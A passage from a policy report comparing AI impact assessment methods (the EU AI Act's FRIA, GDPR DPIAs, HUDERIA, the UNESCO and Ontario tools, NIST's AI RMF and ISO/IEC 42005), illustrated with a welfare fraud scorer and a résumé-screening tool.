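In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the developer. This could save a lot of work for small municipalities that buy the same software, and Straatman and colleagues recommend looking into such sharing for the FRAIA. But a description of the software is easier to share than an account of the people it affects, because two towns may have very different populations. Staff in one town may also overrule the software's scores far more often than staff in the other.

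Other provisions of the Act require public authorities to enter a summary of the assessment's findings in an EU database. Most of the database is public, but entries on policing and migration are not. Banks and insurers do not have to enter a summary. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the documents they need through the market surveillance authority.

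Member states set the penalties for neglecting a FRIA. The Act itself lists breaches that can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The list covers deployers' duties under Article 26, such as following the instructions for use, but not the FRIA duties under Article 27.

### What a DPIA already covers

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a DPIA for extensive profiling that leads to important decisions, so the welfare office would need both assessments. The two overlap, but neither covers everything in the other.

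| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High-risk processing of personal data | First use of a high-risk AI system that Article 27 covers |
| Description | The processing and its purposes | The deployer's process, and the period and frequency of use |
| Necessity and proportionality | Required, for the processing | Not required |
| Risks | To the people whose data the organisation processes | Specific harms to all people and groups likely to be affected |
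| Measures | Safeguards against the risks | Human oversight, steps if harm occurs, and complaints |
| Views of those affected | Sought where appropriate | Not required |
| Regulator | Consulted if a high risk remains despite the safeguards | Notified of the results, with a narrow exemption |

A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) differs from a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) mainly in covering more of the people affected and more of the office's procedures. A claimant's child, for example, may not appear in the data but still goes without when the payment stops. The FRIA also requires the office to describe how investigators will oversee the software and who will handle complaints, which a DPIA may mention only briefly.

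The DPIA is stricter in one respect, since it includes a test of necessity and proportionality, but that test is about the data. An office might justify collecting each piece of information without ever asking whether it should score claimants for fraud at all. For similar reasons, the FRAIA guide says that a DPIA can't replace a FRAIA.

The relationship between the two EU assessments changed in 2026. Under the original text, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* reproduces, the FRIA had to "complement" a DPIA that already met some of the requirements. Deployers may now refer to the relevant parts of their DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. This should remove some of the duplication that annoyed participants in the Dutch trials, but it could also lead an office to copy a passage about data security into the section on harm to families.

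### When the duty starts

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it a few days before that date. The EU's stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The new dates depend on the type of system and its age:

- **2 December 2027:** the duties for the uses in Annex III begin to apply, including Article 27.
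- **2 August 2030:** public authorities must comply for systems that were already on the market or in use before December 2027.
- **No fixed date:** for other older systems, the duties apply only if the design changes significantly after December 2027.

The regulation also delays the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2028. This delay doesn't affect the FRIA, which applies only to the uses in Annex III.

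If the welfare office buys its fraud software in 2026, it may therefore use the software for almost four years without a FRIA, although it needs a DPIA from the start. According to the regulation's preamble, the exemption applies to the type and model of a system, so a bank that first adopts a credit scoring product in 2029 might never need a FRIA if the same product was on sale before December 2027 and its design has not changed.

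The European Commission's AI Office must write the questionnaire that deployers send to the authority, but appears not to have issued one. The July 2026 regulation still says the office "shall develop" it and sets no deadline. Aona AI's *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a software vendor's document that takes the new dates into account, also describes the questionnaire as under development. Deployers can start on the six items now, but they don't know how much detail the office will want.

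### Whether a questionnaire can protect rights

Critics of the questionnaire can point out that rights violations depend on context. *Fundamental rights impact assessment*, a chapter by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, says that compliance "cannot be automated and hard-coded into computer software" and that each use needs to be examined separately. The AI Act allows the AI Office to provide an automated tool, which would make the form quicker to complete but could encourage staff to accept standard answers. An official could complete the EU form alone in an afternoon, whereas one participant in the Dutch trials said that merely writing the answers down would not do justice to the conversation.

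The same chapter also defends standard questionnaires, saying that assessments can follow a systematic approach and provide similar information. Standard questions let an authority compare two hundred welfare offices and pick out the few that report no risks. They also help organisations that would otherwise not know where to begin. Participants in the Dutch trials asked for a shorter form and clearer guidance on what counts as an adequate answer, which a good questionnaire could provide. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out the key elements of a model template. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights have developed a five-phase process for a "meaningful" FRIA. A deployer can hold a proper discussion before filling in the form.

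Both sides can be right about the form, because most of the protection depends on what happens before and after someone fills it in. Article 27 requires neither a discussion beforehand nor a decision from the authority afterwards. This makes it weaker than the Ada Lovelace Institute's design, in which a committee can refuse access. It is also weaker in one respect than the voluntary FRAIA, in which the group must say whether the benefits justify the harm.

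The form is more useful as evidence. Suppose an immigrant family complains to an equality body after losing three months of benefits. If the office wrote in its FRIA that the software flagged immigrants more often, it can't claim ignorance. If it wrote that there was no such risk, the equality body can ask what tests supported that answer. The family's protection would come from equality law, and the FRIA would make the case easier to prove. This only helps if the family suspects the software and complains.

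## Human rights methods from the Council of Europe, UNESCO and Ontario

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to list the risks of harm but gives them no method for judging how bad each harm would be. The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, has published such a method, HUDERIA. It assesses risks to, and impacts on, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's AI committee adopted it in November 2024, building on a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

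### A binding treaty and an optional method

HUDERIA accompanies a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Article 16 requires each country that joins to adopt measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must consider how severe and probable the harms are, continue throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. The article requires testing before first use and consideration of affected people's views only "where appropriate". Each country must also assess whether to ban uses that it considers incompatible with human rights.

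The treaty places the duty on governments, so it does not by itself require a welfare office to assess its systems. The Council of Europe's explanatory report allows a country to sort uses into risk categories by law, to have organisations assess their own systems, or to require such assessments only for certain kinds of system. For private companies, a country can either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU will rely on the AI Act. The treaty does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

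HUDERIA is one way to do what Article 16 requires, but it is not legally binding. A country can join the treaty without using it, and an office in a country that never signed can use it too.

The treaty is not yet in force. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including Britain, Canada and the United States. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. Even if all four came in December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

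### Deciding whether to go further

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) has four elements: a context-based risk analysis (COBRA), stakeholder engagement, a risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan. Users may change the order or leave parts out.

COBRA starts with background research. A team with both technical and non-technical members writes down what the system is for, how much of the work people will still do, whom it could affect and who is responsible for what. The team then looks for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it. These may come from the field where the organisation will use the system, how the developer built it, or how staff will run it.

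The published question lists include examples for comparison. For the number of people affected, the examples are a chatbot run by a charity with 60 employees ("small"), a tool that filters 10,000 job applicants a year ("moderate"), and an identity platform for over 50 million people ("very large"). The welfare office, with the 10,000 claims from the Dutch example, would be "moderate".

Next, the team works out which rights the system could affect and makes a first estimate of how severe and how likely each effect is. The last step is triage. The team can stop there if it finds that the system is unlikely to affect anyone's rights or would affect them only slightly, or if it has decided to abandon the system. Otherwise it continues to the other elements, in as much depth as the risks justify.

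To help with this decision, the team answers what the method calls "zero questions": whether an existing process would solve the problem better, whether the data is good enough, whether the effects would be fair across groups, and whether the organisation has the staff and money to control the risks. These questions partly overlap with the Dutch necessity test. But the Council of Europe sets no threshold for going further, so two offices with the same software could reach different conclusions, and one might never do a full assessment.

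### Asking the people affected

Stakeholder engagement is optional too. A welfare office that chose to do it would first identify the people most at risk and those with the least influence over the system, such as claimants who speak little Dutch. The team would then consider what it might miss because of its members' background, income or position, an exercise called positionality reflection. Finally, the office would decide what it wanted to learn and how to consult people, then carry out the consultation.

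A team of salaried officials may well not know how long a family can manage without a payment. It is useful for them to recognise this, but to find out they need to talk to claimants, which the method does not require. The Ada Lovelace Institute's design, by comparison, specified the number of panellists and their pay.

### Grading one harm

In the third element, assessors identify how each harm could occur, then grade the harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. The first three together make up severity. The method prescribes no points or cut-offs, so the grades below are only an illustration.

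Suppose the office uses the full model from the Dutch example, which selects 400 honest claimants for investigation, and withholds their payments while it investigates. Suppose also that each of these claimants then has a 1 per cent chance of losing their home. The table shows the grades for that harm.

| Variable | What it measures | Losing a home after a wrongly stopped payment |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the harm is for those who suffer it | Very high, especially for families with children or no savings |
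| Scope | How many people it affects, which groups they belong to and for how long | About four households, with effects that may last for years |
| Reversibility | How far the office can restore people to their earlier situation | Low: it can repay the money, but someone else now rents the home |
| Probability | How likely the harm is | Low for any one honest claimant, about 1 in 2,450 |

Scope also covers exposure, the share of a group that suffers the harm. The model is about four times as likely to select an honest immigrant as another honest claimant, so if the chance of eviction is the same for everyone whose payment stops, honest immigrants are also about four times as likely to lose their homes. A table that recorded only "four households" would not show this difference.

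Any one honest claimant has a 1 in 2,450 risk of losing their home, but if the cases are independent, the chance that at least one household loses its home is about 98 per cent. Both figures are correct. An office that wanted a reassuring assessment would choose the first, so it should state whose risk it is measuring.

### Why severity comes before likelihood

Many risk managers multiply the seriousness of a harm by its likelihood. If the office also sends every claimant a confusing letter, and counts an eviction as 500 times worse, the letter scores 1 × 1 = 1 because every claimant receives it. An eviction has a 1 in 2,450 chance, so it scores 500 ÷ 2,450, or about 0.2, and the office would rewrite the letter first.

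Human rights practice ranks harms mainly by severity. The main standard for companies is the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, a company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible. Likelihood still matters, for example in choosing between two equally severe harms, and the company has to address the lesser harms afterwards.

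The main reason is that rights belong to individuals. A family that loses its home is no better off because such losses are rare. A second, practical reason is that before launch an office can usually tell that losing a home would be disastrous, but its estimate of how often that will happen may be little more than a guess. The drawback is that a team can spend its time on a severe but very unlikely harm while common, moderate harms continue.

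Under the same principles, a company cannot make up for violating some people's rights by doing good elsewhere. If the fraud software speeds up payments to 9,000 families, that does not excuse discrimination against 200 others. Benefits count in a proportionality test, but they can't justify a restriction that has failed the test.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an advice note for EU-funded researchers, traces rights assessment from the UN principles to the AI Act. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the note's method rates likelihood and severity on four-level scales for each right separately, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. Good marks for privacy therefore can't offset a serious effect on equality, whereas they can in Canada's total score.

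HUDERIA is less strict, although it takes its definition of severity partly from the UN principles. The Council of Europe has teams set priorities by "relative probability and severity" and lets them use a numerical formula. At triage, the team also considers whether the system's benefits outweigh its risks, and is supposed to consider separately whether the use is incompatible with human rights. The method fits ordinary human rights practice if the office treats incompatibility as a firm limit. If the office instead weighs incompatibility along with the benefits and risks, gains for most claimants could outweigh a violation of the rights of a few.

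### The mitigation plan

The fourth element ranks the possible responses to a harm, from most to least preferred:

- **Avoid:** keep paying claimants until an investigator has found evidence of fraud.
- **Mitigate:** finish each investigation within a week, so that fewer families miss their rent.
- **Restore:** repay the money and help the family find a comparable home.
- **Compensate:** pay damages for what the office cannot put right.

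This order is an improvement on Article 27, which only requires the deployer to state what it will do if the risks materialise. The plan also names who is responsible for each measure, explains where appropriate how people can seek a remedy, and sets out how the office will monitor the system and repeat the assessment. Nobody outside the office has to approve the plan, and publishing the findings is suggested but not required.

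### An unfinished model and a few pilots

The methodology is supposed to come with a fuller set of practical materials, called the HUDERIA Model. So far the Council of Europe has adopted only the COBRA question lists, in November 2025. In February 2026, the national representatives who run the organisation "took note of" the lists, according to the decision (Council of Europe, *HUDERIA Model*, 2026), though a Council of Europe news item says they approved them. The difference has little practical effect because the lists would not be binding either way.

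The Council of Europe has instructed the committee now in charge to produce guidance on consulting people and dividing responsibilities by the end of 2026. The Council's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) shows that in April the committee was still working on both, along with guidelines for buying AI, and postponed the templates for writing up an assessment. A welfare office starting now would have detailed questions for the first element but would have to design much of the rest itself.

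Ukraine has run the best-documented pilot of HUDERIA. *From Treaty to Practice*, by Leslie and Klymchuk, describes how companies tried the method in 2024 and 2025 on products that included a video analytics platform, a fitness app and software that fills in doctors' reports. The digital ministry gave each company a mentor with a legal focus. Participants also asked for basic training in human rights, help with the EU AI Act, and more examples of how severe a harm would be for different groups. In August 2025 the ministry added HUDERIA to the services of its AI sandbox, which gives start-ups expert help with their products.

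Leslie's university helped develop HUDERIA and Klymchuk advises the Ukrainian government, so neither is an independent judge. They conclude that the method leads to better products, but do not describe a product that a company changed or dropped. In their subtitle, they call HUDERIA the world's first human rights impact assessment for AI systems, although four Dutch public bodies had tried the FRAIA in early 2021.

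The other activities have been training events. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025) mentions a course in Strasbourg with about 90 participants and a workshop in Bucharest where trainees worked through a cybercrime scenario. These events show that officials are interested in the method, but not how it performs on a real system.

### UNESCO's tool for buyers

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, published its *Ethical Impact Assessment* in 2023. It puts into practice the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. The tool is mainly for public bodies that buy AI, though developers can also use it.

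The first part covers what the system is for, whether the organisation needs AI at all, who is in charge and whom the team should consult. The second part goes through UNESCO's principles in turn, including fairness, privacy, human oversight, transparency and sustainability. For each principle, the team describes its safeguards and the harm that could still occur.

A buyer has the most power over a vendor before signing the contract. The welfare office could refuse to buy the fraud software until the vendor supplied error rates for immigrants. If it asked a year later, it might have no contractual right to them. The tool works less well if the office has no alternative vendor or no staff who can check the answers.

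Governments have made more visible use of another UNESCO tool, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which examines a country's laws, institutions and skills. The two are easy to confuse, but a government can complete the readiness assessment without assessing any particular system.

### Ontario's discrimination test

The Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission published their *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment* in November 2024. Any public or private organisation that designs, introduces or relies on AI can use it. That includes the provincial bodies, cities and companies that Canada's federal directive does not cover, though the tool does not oblige them to use it.

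Part A follows the steps of a discrimination case. The organisation states the system's purpose, decides whether the risk to human rights is high, and checks whether the system treats people differently on grounds such as race, disability or age. If it does, the organisation considers whether the law permits the difference. It also checks whether the system accommodates people's needs, such as those of a blind claimant who can't use an online form. Part B covers the response: internal procedures, explanations and data quality, consultation, and testing and review.

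This narrower focus makes the tool easier to apply than HUDERIA because the questions follow an established body of law. It would direct the welfare office to the higher error rate for immigrants. It is less suited to a harm that falls equally on everyone, such as a three-month wait for an appeal. Completing the assessment does not settle whether a system is lawful.

It is hard to tell how much organisations use either tool, because neither UNESCO nor the two Ontario commissions appear to run a public register of completed assessments like the Canadian government's portal.

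### Whether small organisations can use these methods

A town with one lawyer and no data scientist would struggle with any of these methods, especially HUDERIA. Ukrainian technology companies needed mentors and a lesson in human rights. The Council of Europe (2026) calls training at local and regional level "an essential condition" for using AI responsibly in government. It has started a course for local authorities, but Europe has tens of thousands of municipalities, and the course will take 40 people from 20 authorities, according to fundsforNGOs, a site that lists grants.

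Defenders can answer that screening spares small organisations most of the work. A town that wants software to schedule refuse collection can stop after COBRA, and only the few systems that threaten people's rights need the full process. This answers the complaint about total workload well, because assessments would soon become a formality if every system needed a full one.

It is a weaker answer to the complaint about expertise, because screening takes expertise too. Someone has to notice that a question about language can stand in for national origin. A town that misses this will conclude that its fraud software is low-risk, and will never reach the stage where claimants or outside experts might correct it. Canada's questionnaire has the same flaw.

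Small organisations can also pose serious risks. A town government serving 20,000 people can cut off a family's income as completely as a national ministry can. The Council of Europe's explanatory report lets countries adjust their demands to what different kinds of company can manage. This is reasonable for paperwork but would be hard to defend for the protection itself.

A fixed list of uses that always need a full assessment, like the one behind Article 27, would spare towns the hardest part of the screening. Benefit fraud detection would get a full assessment even if no one at the town hall had noticed the problem. Towns would still need help with the assessment itself, and the shared pool of moderators that Straatman and colleagues proposed for Dutch municipalities would be cheaper than training a specialist in every town.

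## NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary, like HUDERIA, but leaves even more to its users. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote it for organisations of any size, in any industry, that develop or use AI. It describes the results that good risk management should produce, such as a written estimate of how likely each harm is, and lets each organisation decide how to produce them. It has no questionnaire or score, and organisations don't have to send their results to a regulator.

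Congress ordered the framework in a 2020 law. NIST spent 18 months developing it, with contributions from more than 240 companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies.

### Functions, categories and the Playbook

NIST divides risk management into four functions, which contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
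|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and responsibilities for all its AI systems | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Works out what one system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system for those risks and keeps monitoring them | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides whether to go ahead and how to deal with the main risks | 4 | 13 |

Each subcategory describes a completed task in a sentence or two. Under Measure 2.11, for example, the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. NIST expects most users to begin with Govern, continue with Map and return to each function as the system changes. The subcategories are not a checklist, and a small company may choose the ones it can manage.

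The Playbook, an online companion to the framework, is also voluntary. For each subcategory, it has a short explanation, suggested actions, questions to answer in writing and a reading list.

### Where impact assessment fits

None of the four functions is called impact assessment. Most of what other frameworks mean by the term falls under four subcategories:

- **Govern 4.2:** teams document a system's risks and potential impacts, and communicate about the impacts "more broadly".
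- **Map 1.1:** they record the system's purpose, setting, users, relevant laws, and possible good and bad effects on people and society.
- **Map 5.1:** they estimate the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, using evidence such as past uses of similar systems and public reports of incidents.
- **Map 5.2:** they arrange regular contact with people outside the team and make use of what those people report.

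NIST explicitly recommends impact assessments in its Playbook entry for Govern 4.2. It says organisations should have a policy on them, repeat them regularly and align them with any legal requirements. The assessments may include the views of affected communities, take account of conflicts of interest and inform the decision on whether to use a system.

The reading list for that entry includes AI Now's 2018 proposal, the reports by Data & Society and the Ada Lovelace Institute, and Microsoft's internal template. A company could follow NIST's suggestion by adopting any of these, so the result might be a public process that people can challenge in court or a form that the company's own staff fill in and file.

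### A résumé-screening tool

Suppose a retailer receives 10,000 applications a year for office jobs and wants to buy software that scores résumés. Recruiters would read the 2,000 with the highest scores and reject the rest unread.

The retailer starts with the context. NIST's *Map*, the part of the Playbook on this function, uses hiring as an example and suggests examining how changing a model's objective would affect the number of candidates who get an interview. It also suggests looking for alternatives that don't use AI. The retailer might consider replacing the résumé with three questions about the job, whose answers recruiters could read quickly.

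The team learns from the vendor's documents that the model was trained on records of past hires. They suspect it marks down people with career breaks, many of whom were caring for children or relatives. Recruiters therefore go through last year's applications by hand, find 3,000 qualified applicants and check how the software would have treated them.

| Qualified applicants | Number | Résumé reaches a recruiter | Rejected unread |
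|---|---|---|---|
| No career break | 2,400 | 1,440 (60%) | 960 (40%) |
| Career break | 600 | 240 (40%) | 360 (60%) |

If the software had passed 60 per cent of both groups, recruiters would have read 120 more résumés from qualified people with career breaks. That gives the retailer a fairly good estimate of likelihood. Magnitude is harder to judge. Missing one interview is a modest loss for someone who can apply elsewhere. But if ten other employers use the same product, they may all reject that person, and an employer that studies only its own applicants will not see this.

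NIST lets each organisation choose its own scale for grading impacts, such as red, amber and green, and suggests using it consistently across all systems. The retailer picks amber. Its notes might then look like this:

| Subcategory | Subject | What the retailer might write |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.1 | Context | The software scores applications for office jobs; recruiters use it, and applicants bear the consequences |
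| Map 3.5 | Human oversight | Recruiters read 100 rejected résumés a month, chosen at random |
| Map 5.1 | Likelihood and magnitude | Software rejects 60% of qualified people with career breaks and 40% of others; amber |
| Map 5.2 | Outside views | A group for parents returning to work wants applicants to be able to explain a break |
| Measure 2.11 | Fairness | The gap is 20 percentage points; the vendor will try to reduce it |
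| Measure 3.3 | Appeals | Rejected applicants can ask a recruiter to read their résumé |
| Manage 1.1 | Decision | Go ahead or not, depending on the retailer's risk tolerance |

This is a respectable impact assessment, but the retailer would still have followed the framework if it had written only one line under each heading or spread the answers across five files.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

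The last row of the table depends on Map 1.5, under which the organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, and does not prescribe a level. Organisations should follow any limits in existing law or industry rules, and otherwise define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. In the Playbook, NIST suggests setting a maximum level of risk above which the organisation will not use the system.

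If the retailer had set a maximum gap of 10 percentage points, it would now have to reject the software or get it fixed. A competitor with a limit of 25 points could get the same test results and buy the software anyway. Both would have followed the framework. The competitor might still be breaking discrimination law, but that would be true whether or not it had carried out an assessment.

The definition also fits this case badly because the retailer decides how much risk it is ready to bear, but the applicants are the ones who lose interviews. The applicants may not have a say in that decision, because under Measure 1.3 an organisation consults affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A company that tolerates a lot of risk can therefore justify consulting fewer of the people who might object.

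NIST comes closest to setting a threshold in its description of unacceptable risk. If significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, the organisation should safely stop developing and using the system until it has the risks under control. This guidance would help with software that endangers lives, but few employers would regard losing out on a job interview as severe harm.

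More usefully for the retailer, the Playbook suggests that it consider rejecting a system whose risks are too difficult to map, and that it treat a vendor's obstruction of the mapping as a sign of higher risk. If the vendor refuses to allow the test on last year's applications, the retailer has a good reason to reject the system.

Applicants may never learn what the test found. Govern 4.2 does not specify who should be told about the impacts. Under Manage 1.4, the organisation documents the remaining risks to buyers and "end users", here the recruiters. Manage 4.3 includes affected communities among those to be told about incidents and errors, but a gap that the retailer measured and accepted might count as neither.

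### What the generative AI profile adds

NIST expects users to adapt the framework through profiles, which apply it to a particular industry, technology or use. It gives a hiring profile as an example but does not appear to have published one. NIST's main addition to the framework so far is the Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, which President Biden requested in an executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but NIST still offers the profile.

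The profile covers risks that NIST considers new to generative AI or made worse by it, and suggests actions for each under the four functions. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an anonymous online summary, lists all 12 risks, including false statements presented as fact (which NIST calls confabulation), harmful bias, loss of privacy, information about weapons of mass destruction, and supply chain problems. According to the text reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, the actions focus on governance, tracing where content came from, testing before release, and disclosing incidents.

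The profile would matter to the retailer if the software used a language model to summarise each applicant. The model might leave out a real qualification or invent one. Recruiters might trust a well-written summary too much and stop opening the résumé. The vendor may also have built its product on another company's model and know little about the training data. A team that only compared pass rates between groups could miss all three problems, so using the profile would make the assessment more thorough. But the profile is as voluntary as the rest of the framework, and the retailer still has to decide how many invented qualifications are acceptable.

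### What has changed since the AI Action Plan

In July 2025, the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. As of August 2026, NIST described a revised version as "in progress". The 2023 text remained available, and NIST planned to update the Playbook only after revising the framework. Some websites describe a version 2.0, but in June 2026 NIST's main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, mentioned only the revision of version 1.0.

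The instruction affects some parts of an impact assessment more than others. One of the six Govern categories covers workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, and Map 1.2 calls for a demographically diverse team. NIST will presumably cut or rewrite both. The subcategory on fairness and bias uses none of the listed terms and could remain unchanged. The retailer would then still have guidance to compare pass rates, but might lose the guidance to include someone on the team who can recognize a career break on a résumé.

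In January 2025, NIST (2025) directed readers to a State Department profile that applied the framework to human rights. By June 2026, the main page no longer mentioned the profile.

NIST's newer work deals mostly with security and infrastructure:

- **Critical infrastructure:** in April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile aimed at operators of critical infrastructure. It is a plan for guidance, not yet the guidance itself.
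- **Cybersecurity:** KPMG (2026) describes a preliminary draft that extends NIST's separate cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST intends organisations to use it together with the AI framework.
- **Incidents:** NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a workshop with over 400 participants. They discussed attacks on AI systems, as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

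The work on incidents probably matters most for impact assessment, because Map 5.1 relies partly on public incident reports. If employers shared what went wrong with their hiring software, the retailer would not have to base its estimates on one vendor's documents and one year of applications. So far, NIST has only collected views and identified areas for future work.

The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence", though Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions stay the same for now. NIST has renamed its AI topic page *Super intelligence*, but the page still lists the framework under its old name.

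### Evidence of use

Nobody knows how many organisations have carried out an impact assessment under the framework, since they don't have to report or publish one. Most of the published evidence consists of attempts to make the framework more specific.

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, built a report template from the NIST framework, the EU AI Act and an international standard for managing AI. They also drew on an optional NIST template for impact assessments. Fourteen practitioners and six compliance experts at a large technology company helped them revise the draft. The researchers, most at Nokia Bell Labs, then completed the template for an app that monitors how employees behave in meetings.

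Eight practitioners and five compliance experts compared the result with a report in a more conventional format. They found the new report broader and more complete, and their average ratings for it on four criteria ranged from 3.87 to 4.12 out of 5. This suggests that the framework can be made into a usable form. The participants judged only the document, so the study cannot show whether the assessment improved the app for the employees it monitors.

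Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, adapts the framework to Canada, where federal and provincial rules overlap. Etemad argues that NIST offers no method for connecting its functions to a particular country's laws. The adaptation keeps the four functions, adds 57 controls and ties them to the four impact levels of Canada's federal directive. At Level III, for example, a federal department would see the peer review requirement listed beside the provincial rules on privacy and accuracy. The adaptation thus uses Canadian law to add the fixed duties that NIST left out.

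Etemad, whose company developed the method, demonstrates it on three hypothetical scenarios: visa applications, hospital scans and hiring by a private company in Quebec. The visa scenario shows how much the rating depends on who assigns it. Etemad puts the software at Level III, whereas Canada's immigration department rated its own visa-sorting system at Level II.

NIST said in 2023 that it would evaluate the framework's effectiveness, including whether AI systems become more trustworthy. It does not appear to have published such an evaluation.

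### Whether voluntary guidance can hold anyone to account

The framework creates no accountability by the test that Data & Society took from Mark Bovens. It doesn't require the retailer to explain itself to anyone, let outsiders question the retailer's judgement, or impose consequences if the retailer ignores its own findings. NIST suggests in the Playbook that a team independent of the developers assess a system's impacts, but the team can be internal, and the retailer can skip the suggestion. NIST acknowledges that organisations need suitable incentives and accountability mechanisms, and that "use of the AI RMF alone will not lead to these changes".

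The framework also gives organisations a lot of freedom to choose which harms to address. In 2022, UC Berkeley researchers commenting on a draft objected that organisations would measure and respond only to the "most significant risks", and recommended covering all identified risks. NIST partly adopted this recommendation. Under the final text, organisations start by measuring the most significant risks and document any they will not measure, but they plan responses only to the risks they consider high priority, a judgement based partly on the resources available. If the résumé software cannot read the layout that a handful of blind applicants use, the retailer may record the problem, call it rare and expensive to fix, and take no further action.

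Defenders of the framework can point out that no single set of thresholds would suit a résumé scorer, a cancer detector and a warehouse robot. A 20-point gap in pass rates may be intolerable in hiring but meaningless in a system that sorts parcels. Fixed rules would also have taken longer to agree on and would soon be outdated. The guidance also has some substance. EPIC, a US privacy group that campaigns for stronger protections, highlights its advice to prefer non-AI solutions where they are more trustworthy, and to stop using systems that exceed the organisation's maximum tolerance.

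The better argument for flexibility is that NIST supplies a shared vocabulary, and legislatures or customers can add the missing obligations. Many federal agencies have built the framework into their AI policies, according to Etemad, and some state laws refer to it. KPMG thinks regulators may come to use even the voluntary cybersecurity draft as a benchmark.

This works well only if the law or contract is more specific than the framework. A statute that rewards companies just for following the framework would treat the retailer and its more tolerant competitor alike, since both did what NIST describes. A contract can be stricter, since the retailer could require the vendor to supply the Measure 2.11 results before signing, keep the gap within 10 points and let an outside tester check the figures. The retailer could also reserve the right to cancel if the gap grows. The contract should name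 the version of the framework it refers to, because NIST is still rewriting it.

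## The international standard ISO/IEC 42005

The retailer could write an international standard into its contract with the vendor instead of drawing up its own list of demands. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, explains how an organisation can set up impact assessments for its AI systems and what to record in each one. It is voluntary guidance, and *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) confirms that organisations cannot be certified against it. They can be certified against a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management and requires impact assessments.

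The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write computing standards through a joint committee. National standards bodies send experts to the committee's AI subcommittee, which prepared ISO/IEC 42005. Work began in August 2022, according to *Information technology*, a page about the project from the German standards body DIN. The guidance is for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI.

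ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) is 39 pages long and costs 181 Swiss francs. The opening pages are free in previews such as BSI's *AI system impact assessment* (2025), the British edition. A longer extract is available from ISO/IEC's final draft of *AI system impact assessment* (2025), which has the same main headings as the published text. The published wording may differ for details below that come only from the draft.

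### Setting up the process

The first half of the standard covers procedure. The organisation decides when to assess its systems and how thoroughly. Under the draft, the organisation can limit assessments to "high-risk" systems, but it should write down what counts as high-risk and what triggers an assessment. It can use a short version of the assessment to screen systems.

The draft also lists changes that should prompt an organisation to consider a new assessment, including changes in the system's users, data or performance, the law, and the places where the organisation operates. The organisation should reassess before making the change. If the retailer wanted to use its résumé scores for warehouse jobs too, it would first assess the effects on warehouse applicants.

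An assessment can cover a whole system or one component, and under the draft, organisations with several connected systems should consider assessing them together. Someone has to set the scope, find the staff and money, and contact the people who can contribute. The draft's examples of contributors include labour representatives and the legal and sales departments, but not the people a system makes decisions about.

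The organisation also sets thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. The draft defines a sensitive use as one that can seriously harm people or society, and a restricted use as one that a law, a contract or the organisation's own policy limits. Scoring résumés would probably be sensitive. According to CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's summary of the published standard, the thresholds should reflect the law, ethical frameworks, the state of the art and the expectations of those concerned. The organisation also records what happens when a use crosses a threshold, such as referral to senior managers.

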